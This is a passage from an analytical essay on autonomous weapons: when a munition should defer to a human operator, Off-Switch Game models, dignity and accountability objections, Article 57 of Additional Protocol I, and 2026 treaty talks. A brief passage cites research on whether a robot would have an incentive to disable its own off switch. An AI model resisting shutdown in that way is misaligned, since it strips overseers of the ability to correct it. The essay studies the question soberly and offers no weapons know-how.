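The rule also works only if the software's confidence is accurate. In the double-counting example, the munition should have been 98.3 per cent confident and asked the operator, but its inflated confidence would have led it to attack. An army would need about 300 tests in a row without a mistake to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that software makes mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, and the result would apply only to conditions similar to those in the tests. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon has no single level of reliability, because reliability depends on the task, the setting and the user; a rifle that rarely jams in a forest, for example, may jam often in a desert.

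A machine's confidence is sometimes about the wrong thing. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition of autonomous weapons covers ordinary systems that have existed for decades. One example is the anti-radiation missile, which generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view and cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. *Reliability Standards* says such missiles "predictably misbehave" if soldiers use them where there are both. The missile could correctly identify a transmitter with complete confidence, but it would never refer the decision to a person, because it does not estimate whether the transmitter is military.

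### What it is worth to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses handing off in a more general form. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly how good the act would be for her. That value is called U, and being switched off is worth 0.

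Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the possibilities. A fully rational human who knows U will allow the act when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so waiting for her is worth

E[max(U, 0)]

This is always at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the same reasoning shows why free information never lowers the expected value of a decision; here, the information is the human's choice. In the farmland example, acting at once is worth 4.5. A perfect operator would allow every right hit and stop every wrong one, so deferring to her would be worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

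A real operator makes mistakes. If she allows an act of value U with probability π(U), the expected value of waiting is E[π(U) × U]. If she allows 90 per cent of right strikes and 20 per cent of wrong ones, that value is 7.55. As before, deferring to her is worse than attacking without her if she stops more than about 42 per cent of right strikes.

When the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and stopping, is

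Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) measures how much more likely the human is to allow the act as the act gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done. Waiting is worth more when the robot is very uncertain and her choices track what is good, and less when the robot already has a strong case and she often overrules it anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

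The calculated effect of human error depends on the assumption that people mostly err when little is at stake. That assumption is too optimistic for war, as Kabul and the Vincennes showed.

They also found that too much confidence makes a robot hard to correct, while too little makes it ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion. Both are mainly about whether a robot would have an incentive to disable its own off switch. A simple munition has no such incentive, but its designers can use the same calculation to decide whether to make it wait.

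Even a perfectly rational human can be the wrong person to ask if she sees too little. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, and the machine can sometimes do better by acting without waiting for her. For example, a munition may have filmed rockets on a vehicle before the crew covered the vehicle with a net, while the operator sees only the net and sensibly aborts. The munition could send her the earlier film, but a jammed or slow link may not carry it, and she may not have time to watch it.

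### When nobody answers

Suppose the munition is 95 per cent confident, and a fifth of the targets escape if it waits to ask the operator. Attacking at once is worth 4.5 on average. If the munition asks and she answers, the attack is worth 6.04 on average. If she doesn't answer, the munition can abort, which is worth nothing, or attack late, which is worth 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if an answer gets through at least 75 per cent of the time when silence means abort, or at least 37 per cent when silence means attack.

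When nobody answers, the munition should abort if a wrong hit does 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, because attacking at 95 per cent confidence would then do more harm than good. At 100 units, attacking seems better, and the enemy's incentive to jam the link is a further reason to attack.

Whether a person has already looked at the target also matters. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a small Ukrainian attack drone that locks onto a target and continues after losing its signal. If a pilot has identified the vehicle and the link fails a few seconds before impact, continuing is fairly easy to defend. The pilot can no longer recall the drone, but has recently made a judgment about that vehicle. If a munition found the vehicle by itself and requested help because its confidence was low, no person has made that judgment.

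When a weapon's request goes unanswered and nobody has looked at the target, the better default is to abort the attack or keep circling. A ship's defences against incoming missiles need a different default, because doing nothing may kill the crew. Designers have to choose the default before launch, because the weapon cannot get clarification when no reply comes.

### Recognising a child and judging what is proportionate

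Some critics doubt that machines can apply the laws of war at all. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, points out that some rules are exact while others rely on words such as "reasonable", which are hard to define. Rules also have to be reconciled with one another. For example, a treaty protects marked medical vehicles, but soldiers' orders have often let them fire on unmarked vehicles that may be carrying the wounded.

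Engineers might avoid these difficulties by training a machine on examples of lawful behaviour. Schieman has some sympathy for this idea but objects that the machine might learn a rule that only approximates the ban on targeting civilians, with exceptions nobody has noticed. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, adds that programmers can't foresee every situation and that a learning machine's answers become less reliable the further it gets from its training.

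Progress in AI has weakened part of this argument. Schieman wrote soon after ChatGPT appeared, and accepted that machines might overcome these obstacles sooner than expected. The best general models of late 2026 can interpret vague language, reconcile conflicting rules and solve problems unlike those in their training, so the claim that only humans can work with abstract rules is no longer plausible. The objection about hidden exceptions is still serious, because good answers in a thousand tests do not show exactly what rule a model has learned.

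How much this progress helps depends on the kind of judgment. Engineers can usually check later whether a figure on the screen was a child, so they can measure how often the software gets it wrong. Whether destroying a rocket launcher justifies a high risk of killing that child is a question of proportionality. The answer depends on how many people the rockets threaten and what else the army could do about them, which a camera can't show. A model that knew the commander's plans might reason about this as well as many officers do. But experienced officers and lawyers disagree about such cases, so there is no agreed set of right answers to test it against.

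A small, disposable weapon may also be unable to carry the computers that advanced AI needs, as Galliott and Scholz pointed out in 2018. Chips have improved since then, but the most capable models still run in data centres. A weapon would need a communications link to use one, and it could often use that link to reach a person as well.

Before launch, a commander can decide how much risk to bystanders the target justifies and turn this into a limit the munition can check, such as breaking off if it detects more than two people within 50 metres. This would be one way to carry out the kind of directive Devitt proposes. Such a limit works badly if people are indoors or the target suddenly becomes more important, so those are good cases to refer to an operator.

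Bellaby thinks a machine that could reflect on morality for itself would be too unpredictable to use as a weapon, because it could question its own principles and reject its orders. This is a strong objection to letting such a machine choose targets, but a weaker one if the machine can only refuse, because the army can usually retry the strike after an unexpected refusal. Soldiers can also refuse unlawful orders, and armies still find them useful.

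### Learning on live targets

MacIntosh also describes a case in which events force an army to train a robot in real battles. Keeping a human in the loop might prevent some mistakes, but he argues that letting the robot learn could do more good overall. Once it makes good moral decisions, the army can copy what it has learned into other robots, whereas human officers have to learn largely one at a time.

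In the worked example, each strike is worth 3.05 less without the good reviewer, so 1,000 training strikes would lose 3,050 in value. If this training reduced the software's rate of wrong targets from 5 to 4 per cent, each later strike without a reviewer would be worth 1.1 more. That gain would make up for the loss after about 2,800 strikes, which is not many for a large army.

However, the people who die during the training are not the ones who benefit from it. If 5 per cent of the targets are wrong, removing a reviewer who would have caught 80 per cent of them means 40 more wrong strikes in the first 1,000. The victims were not liable to be killed and did not agree to be part of an experiment. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to be killed will object to this even if it does save lives later.

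The army could also get much of the same training without removing the reviewer. The robot could record what it would have done while a human made the decision, and engineers could compare the two afterwards. Each time the operator aborted an attack, the engineers would have an example to study. They could also use simulations and film of old attacks. These methods would not teach the robot how people react to its own behaviour, so it might still learn something extra from acting alone. MacIntosh's argument works only if that extra learning is valuable enough to justify the additional deaths.

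To learn from their decisions, robots also need feedback on whether those decisions were right. A chess program gets this feedback at the end of every game, but an army may never discover who was in a vehicle it destroyed. A robot that had learned from the military's first assessment of the Kabul strike would have counted the deaths of Ahmadi and the children as a success, and copying its training to every other robot would have spread the error.

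## Does it matter who decides, if the decision is right?

Suppose software reviews attacks as well as a good operator does. It catches the same share of wrong targets, cancels the same share of justified strikes and takes the same time. By the calculations so far, an army could let either one check the vehicle in the farmland. Some philosophers and lawyers think a person should still do it, because a killing that no human has judged would violate the target's dignity, leave nobody to answer for it, or deny an enemy the respect that soldiers owe each other.

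Philosophers call such objections deontological. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), explain that such an objection would count against an autonomous weapon even if the weapon achieved a just aim with the fewest casualties on all sides. If the software and the operator make equally good decisions, even a slight wrong in leaving the decision to software is enough to favour the operator. How serious that wrong is becomes important when the operator makes more mistakes than the software, because other people then die for the sake of the target's dignity.

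Such a tie would be hard to establish. The lawyer Bo points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that there are no good statistics on how often people make mistakes in targeting.

### A death that no person has judged

In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) told the United Nations that robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. When he presented the report, he warned of "mechanical slaughter", according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes his reason, that machines lack "morality and mortality". He seems to have meant that only someone who can die understands what it is to take a life. In a later essay, he added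 that a human should decide "afresh" each time, even if a machine would be more accurate.

But the 2013 report also says that if machines could follow the law of war better than people, there might be an obligation to use them. Anyone who accepts both statements has to decide how many more mistaken killings they would accept to keep the decision with a human.

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) reaches a similar conclusion from the rights to life and due process. He argues that nobody may let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined "in each and every case" that the force is morally and legally legitimate. He says due process includes a right to question whether a rule fits the circumstances and to appeal to human reason. He thinks similar arguments might apply to automated arrests, evictions and refusals of healthcare.

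This argument is most convincing in police work, where a suspect can explain himself or give up. No one gives soldiers under artillery fire a chance to do either. MacIntosh adds that a suitably programmed machine might listen to its target, leave the decision to a human, or just kill him, and that a human attacker might do any of these too.

Asaro could reply that the target need not speak, as long as somebody asks whether the rule fits. A rule that treats armed men as fighters is a bad fit for an armed farmer guarding his goats. But the software in this comparison detects such exceptions as often as a person does. The remaining claim is that the target deserves a person's judgement for its own sake. Some people would likewise want a human jury in a criminal trial even if software convicted fewer innocent people.

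### What MacIntosh's cases show

MacIntosh thinks the important thing is "meaningful moral control", by which he means that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about. He tests the appeal to dignity with several cases. In one, we choose between a bad human who would kill someone undeserving and a good robot that would kill only the deserving. He says we would pick the robot, and nearly everyone would. But the robot is also the better judge, so the example can't show whether people would be indifferent between a good robot and an equally good human.

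In one thought experiment, fighters from Islamic State are about to overrun your village, and an automatic sentry gun is the only defence. Of course you would switch it on. This shows that any indignity to the attackers matters less than a massacre, not that there is no indignity. MacIntosh himself says that something bad can still be worth doing, like grabbing a hot door handle to escape a fire. A better test would add a second gun, just as effective, that fires only when a villager approves the target. Anyone who would feel obliged to use the second gun believes that a human decision has some value of its own.

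In another case, you are about to be captured and can choose between a quick death from a machine and a slow beheading by your captor. You would prefer the machine, but mainly because it would hurt less. You would also be giving the order yourself, which makes this closer to suicide than to an attack. MacIntosh mentions a version in which the machine itself decides that all hope is lost and kills you. That version is much more like an autonomous weapon, and many people would probably want to keep that decision for themselves.

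He argues more convincingly that a human killer can make a death worse. Someone who begs for his life and sees that his killer could spare him, but won't, may suffer more than someone facing a machine, which MacIntosh compares to a natural disaster. He accepts that this depends on who the human is. A dying person might much prefer a loving spouse to a euthanasia machine. The point also applies mostly to killing at close range, since the rocket crew under the trees would never see the operator's face.

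Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, explains why such preferences prove little. Civilians in a war zone might prefer autonomous weapons to badly trained, heavily armed 19-year-olds. But they face that choice only because an army has put their lives at risk, so Sparrow regards their consent as coerced. Their choice may be rational without justifying what the army does. His objection applies less directly to the quick death, because the captor, not the machine's supplier, creates that dilemma. It applies fully to an army that offers people a choice between its robots and its soldiers.

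MacIntosh also imagines someone dying of thirst in a desert, where a drone drops water to whoever is in the hottest part. Nobody would refuse the water because a machine had chosen them, so he asks why harm should be different. The case shows that a machine can single someone out without degrading them. But harming people needs a justification that helping them does not, which is why we may leave water for a stranger we know nothing about but may not shoot him. That justification may partly depend on a person having considered the stranger's life, and the drone case doesn't show otherwise.

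His last two cases concern people who have done terrible things. In one, the victims' dignity requires that their murderer die, and a robot may be the only way to kill him. In the other, a murderer may have lost any right to be killed by a human. Even if these claims are true of terrorists, they are not true of conscripts loading rockets.

### Who answers for the death?

Robert Sparrow's 2007 article *Killer Robots* makes a different objection. As Skerker and colleagues reconstruct it, an army may wage war only if somebody can justly be held morally responsible for the enemy deaths it causes. If a sophisticated machine chooses whom to kill, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for that choice, it makes no sense to blame the machine, and there is nobody else to blame. An army that fought this way would therefore be treating the enemy like vermin.

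Two members of Skerker's group had replied that if a machine never made mistakes, it would be mysterious why anyone needed to answer for them. That reply does not apply to a machine that is only as good as a person. In the earlier worked example, one attack in a hundred would still kill the wrong people even after the review, and the victims' families would want to know who was responsible.

A better reply is that the commander can answer for using the weapon. A court could ask why she sent a weapon with that error rate to an area full of farms, even if it could not ask her why the software picked this truck. This reply holds as long as she could have known roughly what the weapon would do. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), considers the problem of accountability gaps significantly overstated, while Bo's title calls them inevitable. Sparrow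 had become more cautious by 2016. He suspected that his argument needed a richer idea of autonomy, and thought at least some of the weapons then in development would have no agency at all.

Having a person make the decision also doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held responsible for it, as the aftermath of the Kabul strike showed. It makes holding someone responsible easier, but the army or a court still has to do it.

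### What enemies owe each other

Sparrow accepts that machines might distinguish targets well in some settings, such as attacks on warships or tanks, but asks whether using them would still be wrong. He draws his answer from Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay *War and Massacre*. Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to someone, even in war, must be aimed at him as a person, and that he should be able to recognise this. On this view, a soldier may shoot an enemy because the enemy is fighting. Sparrow argues that if a machine selects the target, nobody has decided whether that enemy should live or die, so nobody relates to him as a person in the way Nagel requires.

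But Sparrow sees a problem with this argument, which treats the robot as the killer when it may be only a tool. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away seldom knows who will die, and a soldier who lays a landmine leaves it to kill whoever steps on it. If those attackers can respect the people they kill, so can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon.

Sparrow therefore argues instead that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, but it is wrong because it expresses contempt, and societies differ about what counts as mutilation. He cites a survey that found strong hostility to letting robots kill people, and infers that most people see this as profoundly disrespectful. He admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than their critics would like, but thinks it is enough to justify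 a treaty.

If respect depends on convention, it matters whose convention it is. Nagel's principle is that the target should be able to recognise the respect, so his own community's views seem more important than a survey of anyone else. MacIntosh comes close to conceding this when he says that an army that wants to win the peace may have to respect its enemies' idea of a dignified death, and so avoid killing them with robots. He adds that this might even be a moral duty, worth some risk to the army's own soldiers. Asaro appealed more broadly to public morality in 2016, counting everyone's expectations and not only the enemy's.

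The little evidence about how people experience such attacks does not clearly favour a human decision. Ozlem Ulgen, a critic of autonomous weapons, cites data on drone killings in Yemen as evidence that people suffer more when machines target them. Heller points out that those drones had human pilots. If people there felt degraded, having a distant operator make the final decision had not prevented it.

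### The contract between combatants

Skerker and colleagues agree with Sparrow that these weapons show disrespect, but think he has not found the reason. They begin with the traditional view that soldiers on both sides of a war may kill each other without wronging each other. They suggest that each soldier has in effect given up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and has gained permission to attack them in return.

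On their account, soldiers can give up this right only to someone capable of having duties. That capacity requires understanding what a life is worth, which people learn from having projects of their own and knowing that they will die. A machine therefore can't hold the permission to kill, and an officer can't pass hers on to it. Similarly, a client who shows an accountant her finances has not agreed to let him send them to another firm. On this view, every target of such a machine is illegitimate, even an armed enemy in battle.

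Skerker and colleagues argue that a machine could follow the rules of war better than people do without being a moral agent. They are responding to a dilemma. If a weapon is simple, it is a tool, and the officer who uses it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to obey the rules, it seems to be a moral agent, and soldiers could include it in their contract. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons. But they reply that soldiers break the rules for several reasons, including mistaking a camera for a gun, reacting too slowly, and weighing the moral considerations wrongly. A sophisticated machine could do better just by seeing more clearly and reacting faster.

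On this view, the simple munition over the farmland is probably a tool, so it would not breach the contract even if it hit a farmer's truck. Oddly, a more sophisticated weapon that spared the farmer would breach the contract by hitting the launcher.

The accountant example is also weaker than it seems. The client could have agreed to let the accountant consult another firm, and few clients object when an accountant uses tax software. Soldiers might similarly accept attacks by machines if that gave them a better chance of surrendering safely. They would be giving the enemy officer, who can have duties, permission to use the machine. Skerker and colleagues deny that she would then be the one targeting them, which is the point in dispute.

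Skerker and colleagues also wrote that a machine could not tell moral rules apart from rules for matching shirts and ties. Language models in late 2026 can easily explain the difference. Skerker and colleagues would say that explaining it is not the same as feeling the force of a moral rule, and they doubt that a machine can feel anything. Testing how accurately a machine decides could not settle whether it feels that force.

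They offer the argument to explain a common aversion to autonomous weapons, though one of the three doesn't fully share that aversion. They take no position on whether the argument outweighs saving lives. In an earlier paper that Heller quotes, Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wrote that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override their objection to such weapons.

### Torpedoes, bombers and barrages

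Heller argues that objections of this kind also apply to weapons that armed forces have used for decades. An autonomous weapon does not decide anything, he says, because it carries out rules that people gave it. If the objection is that nobody chose the particular victim, the same is true of the Mark 46 torpedo, which has been in service since the early 1960s and goes after any submarine within its range. Soldiers lay down barrage fire to fill an area, regardless of who is in it, and a B-52 crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the faces of the people below.

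Schwarz and Renic answer in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that Heller's examples are not comparable. The weapons that worry critics use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics. A soldier who fires into an area may not know who is there, but understands what it means to kill them. Schwarz and Renic doubt that programming a weapon in advance is the same as making "the in-the-moment decision to kill". They are concerned that the machine takes over a role that used to depend on human judgement, though they don't think it decides as a person would.

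In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller objects that critics who predict crueller wars between machines never explain why having a person make each decision would restrain the violence. He says he would happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines turned out unable to follow the law as well as soldiers. His objection is fair, but it does not address the view that the target is wronged when a machine decides, even if no extra people die. Heller accepts that there is no way to rebut that view.

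His comparison with older weapons shows that critics must be consistent, but they could do that by condemning some older weapons too. Sparrow notes that many people are already uneasy about landmines and anonymous killing at long range. The torpedo also differs from the weapons that worry Schwarz and Renic. A captain who fires a torpedo where only enemy submarines operate has settled almost everything about who will die, while an officer who sends a drone into a town to find "militants" leaves most of that undecided.

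### The last moment or the whole decision

How much a late human check adds therefore depends on what the person at launch left open.

| Weapon | What a person chose at launch | What a later human check could add |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile aimed at a building | This building | A look at who is there now, if the missile can still turn away |
| Artillery barrage | This area | Nothing once the shells are in the air |
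| Homing torpedo | Any submarine within range | Little, if only enemy submarines are there |
| Munition over the farmland | Any rocket launcher in the area | The first human judgement about this vehicle |
| Drone hunting "militants" in a town | A type of person | The first human judgement about this person |

A person has already chosen the missile's target and can answer for that choice. A later check may still reveal that a bus has stopped outside, but this comparison assumes that software would notice the bus as often as a person would. The drone in the town is about to kill a man whom no person has yet judged, so all three objections apply.

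A veto in the last few seconds would do little to satisfy these arguments. Asaro wants a "considered and informed" decision, and an operator who doesn't use her veto because she has only just seen the picture has not made one. Heyns warned that a supervisor's power to override a robot may mean little if the robot decides in nanoseconds on information she can't see. She might also take the blame for a death she had no real chance to prevent. The contract argument is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy, because it requires someone capable of understanding what killing means but doesn't require her to stop and think about it. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that people using the American targeting system Maven could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. A person with a conscience makes each approval, but few people would say that approving targets at that rate shows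 respect for the people targeted.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, asks Congress to set a minimum decision window for autonomous attacks that kill. That would prevent the two-second veto, but more time doesn't help an operator whose picture of the target is useless. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that people can control these weapons in various ways and that workable policies must classify those ways carefully. Approving a strike on a particular vehicle ten minutes before impact, with good images and time to ask questions, would satisfy Asaro's demand better than watching the weapon dive. Dignity, responsibility and respect are reasons for a person to judge the target properly, but they give little support to O'Connell's view that the judgment must come near the moment of death.

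They are also objections to killing, so they do not count against a machine that calls off an attack. A false abort can lead to deaths, but it does not subject anyone to a death that no person has judged. If an operator has approved an attack on the vehicle under the trees, software could make every later check during the dive, and the decision to kill would still be hers. If she calls off the attack and the software resumes it because its confidence is higher than hers, the machine has decided to kill, even if it is right about the launcher.

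## What do the laws of war and states require?

Most states have accepted Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 of the protocol requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if the attack can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule covers every kind of weapon, including those developed since 1977.

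### Apparent to whom?

Some duties in Article 57 fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the cancellation rule does not specify who must notice the problem or stop the attack. A 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies the rule mainly to the people carrying out the attack, who are most likely to see that something is wrong. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule binds only people with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend.

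Suppose the enemy jams the link to the munition over the farmland, and a school bus then parks beside the rocket launcher. The operator can't see the bus, and couldn't stop the attack even if she could. On the British reading, she has no duty to cancel it, so an army could avoid the rule by using weapons that send no information back to the operator.

Other parts of Article 57 close most of this loophole. Attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians, and planners must take all feasible precautions when they choose weapons and methods. The commander must therefore consider before launch what could change during the flight and whether anyone could respond. If she has two equally effective munitions and can recall only one, she needs a good reason to send the other over a road that school buses use.

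The longer a weapon flies, the more likely it is that a lasting change will make the attack unlawful. If the chance of such a change is 0.5 per cent each minute, the chance that one has happened is about 18 per cent after 40 minutes (1 − 0.995⁴⁰) and about 53 per cent after two and a half hours, which is how long a Harpy can search. A commander who cannot recall the weapon has to include that risk in her original judgment.

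States disagree about whether constant care means that someone must keep watching. At talks in Geneva in September 2026, Norway said that constant care "requires reassessment as circumstances change", according to an automatic, unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). But armies have used long-range artillery and ballistic missiles for decades, and states have not treated them as unlawful merely because nobody can recall them. The more defensible reading is that an army must keep watching when it can do so without serious military disadvantage, but need not build recall into every weapon. O'Connell's proposed treaty would go well beyond this, because it might oblige states to refit their ballistic missiles.

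The protocol is stricter about surrender. Article 41 protects a person who is recognised as out of the fight, and also one who "should be recognized" as such in the circumstances, so an attacker can't escape the rule just by failing to look. It is less clear what a commander should have recognised if she was not watching and had sent a weapon that cannot tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one. She probably should not have sent it where surrender was likely.

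### Can a machine do the cancelling?

Article 57 requires the attack to stop, but does not require a person to stop it. The army complies if the munition's software detects the bus and breaks off the attack. If the software misses the bus, the commander has to answer for relying on it, because the law places its duties on people and states.

Software is better suited to checking what the target is than to judging whether the expected harm is excessive. If it checks only the commander's preset limit on bystanders, it will not detect that the reason for the attack has gone, for example when planes are sent to attack a bridge because of a siege and the siege ends before they arrive.

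In another, more awkward case, the camera records the bus clearly but the software has no category for buses. Nothing has become apparent to a person, and the software has not responded to the bus, though an investigator could see it on the film afterwards. Any legal fault would lie in the earlier choice to use that software without anyone watching.

### When the attacker is in doubt

Article 50 of the protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. That presumption applies less clearly to a launcher-shaped object under a tarpaulin, because its normal purpose may not be obvious.

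Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. The munition in the earlier example attacked at 95 per cent confidence when it could not reach an operator. That left a one-in-twenty chance that the vehicle was a farmer's truck, which is some doubt, but if any doubt ruled out an attack, soldiers could hardly ever fire. Britain declared that the presumption about people applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect her troops.

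If a weapon asks for help because its target might be civilian and gets no reply, the presumption is a legal reason for it to hold fire. But the presumption works only if a person or the software registers the doubt. The planners of the Minab strike apparently relied on outdated images, and if they were sure the school was a military site, the presumption would not have stopped them. A munition that counts the same misleading image five times has the same weakness, because the repetition falsely raises its confidence and removes the doubt that should have made it stop.

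### States outside the protocol

The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 57 was not binding treaty law for any of the three main parties to the 2026 Iran war. Customary law, which binds states through general practice, fills much of the gap. The ICRC's 2005 study of it includes a similar rule that each side must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack. In 2023, the Pentagon changed its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military objectives.

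States disagree about how much of the protocol has become customary law. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said on the last day of the September talks that it could accept a text saying what states "must" do only on the understanding that this referred to each state's existing obligations. It added that its agreement did not mean it recognised those rules as settled customary law.

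### The Pentagon's rule on stopping

US policy deals more directly with what the weapon itself must do. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended must either stop or request input. If nobody responds to the request, the weapon may not continue. The directive also requires controls that give trained operators clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

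The rule does not cover attacks that seem to be going as planned, so it would not stop a munition that had mistaken a farmer's truck for a launcher, as long as the truck was in the right field and the attack was within the allotted time. The directive also does not require every autonomous weapon to have a recall link.

The directive is also an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress or other states. President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the text, and that period ended on 3 September 2026. A newer edition may therefore differ from the 2023 provisions.

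### Weapons that expire

International law has required some weapons to disable themselves for more than a century. A Hague convention of 1907 forbade navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. It also required torpedoes to become harmless if they missed. Nobody could recall these weapons, and they could damage a merchant ship as easily as a warship, though they did not choose targets as a modern autonomous munition does.

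The most detailed modern rules are in Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They apply to anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery. At least 90 per cent of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. With both features, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

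An army may hand-lay anti-personnel mines that lack these features, but only inside a marked area that it fences or otherwise protects and that its soldiers monitor. It must clear the mines before it leaves, unless it hands the area to another state that accepts the same duties. The standard is looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines. They must, "to the extent feasible", have a mechanism that disables them once they no longer serve their military purpose.

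These rules fit MacIntosh's view that the problem with landmines is the lack of a plan to deactivate them when the war ends. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, by contrast, bans anti-personnel mines no matter how soon they expire. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the convention between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the threat from Russia.

The case for a complete ban is that an expiry date cancels a decision to kill without anyone revisiting it. For its first 30 days, a mine will kill a child as readily as a soldier. The timer protects people who come later, without any judgment about who they are. A timer is an important safeguard for a sentry gun or an underwater weapon that might wait for months. A loitering munition runs out of fuel within hours, so its time limit has to be short compared with how quickly the situation on the ground can change. With the earlier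 0.5 per cent chance of a change each minute, limiting the search to 20 minutes would cut the risk from 53 per cent to about 10 per cent.

### The December 2025 draft

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch.

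The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates had debated the meaning of that phrase in September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). To achieve such judgement and control, the draft said states should take measures such as limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and how many attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention.

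The draft said that states should ensure that weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have a mechanism to destroy or disable themselves. Because of the "or", a munition with a two-hour timer and no radio receiver would qualify, and so would one with no time limit that an operator could switch off. If a bus arrives ten minutes into the munition's search for a target, the timer won't protect it, but an operator who is watching may be able to switch the munition off. If the operator's base has been destroyed, only the timer will end the search.

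In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can lose their military status before the weapon strikes, as when a bus that has been carrying soldiers goes back to carrying civilians. A tank's status rarely changes like that, so the restriction would reduce the need to revisit a decision, although civilians could still walk up to the tank and its crew could still surrender.

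### Ireland's phrase

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined that the expected effects of an attack would comply with the law. Norway objected that under this proposal a judgment before activation seemed to be enough. Pakistan likewise feared that a state could meet the requirement by judging in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards.

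Ireland suggested the wording that became the centre of the dispute. Under this wording, people would have to make the necessary legal judgment and "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation, however control was exercised. In their recorded speeches, Finland, Singapore and Pakistan all connected the wording with the Irish delegation, and Finland quoted it as part of "the Irish proposal".

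Singapore said that this would be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, leaving no time for a person to intervene meaningfully. It also thought the wording implied constant human control, which would contradict autonomy. Israel had "serious concerns" about the proposal and argued that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its settings and mission planning, without supervising the weapon continuously. Turkey, in its statement on the last day, also rejected any reading that required constant direct human control at every phase.

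Norway and Pakistan replied that Ireland's text expressly stated that it did not imply constant direct control. They read it as requiring the ability to act when a new judgment was legally required. This answers the objection that someone would have to supervise every second of a flight, but the proposal is still demanding. A commander who launches a fire-and-forget munition on a two-hour flight cannot act on a later judgment, even if she would need to do so only once.

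Finland raised the more basic problem that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can stop the attack. It wanted to delete the words "throughout the operation of the system". It also said that an autonomous weapon's own software could abort "at any point of the authorized operation". That claim is too strong, because software also reaches a point after which it can't abort, though usually later than the operator does.

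Norway offered a compromise under which people would keep the capacity to apply their judgments, "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". Of these proposals, it came closest to a duty to revisit a decision. Someone would have had to reconsider when the facts changed, much as the best agents in the Tileworld experiments did, but there would have been no timetable or required final check.

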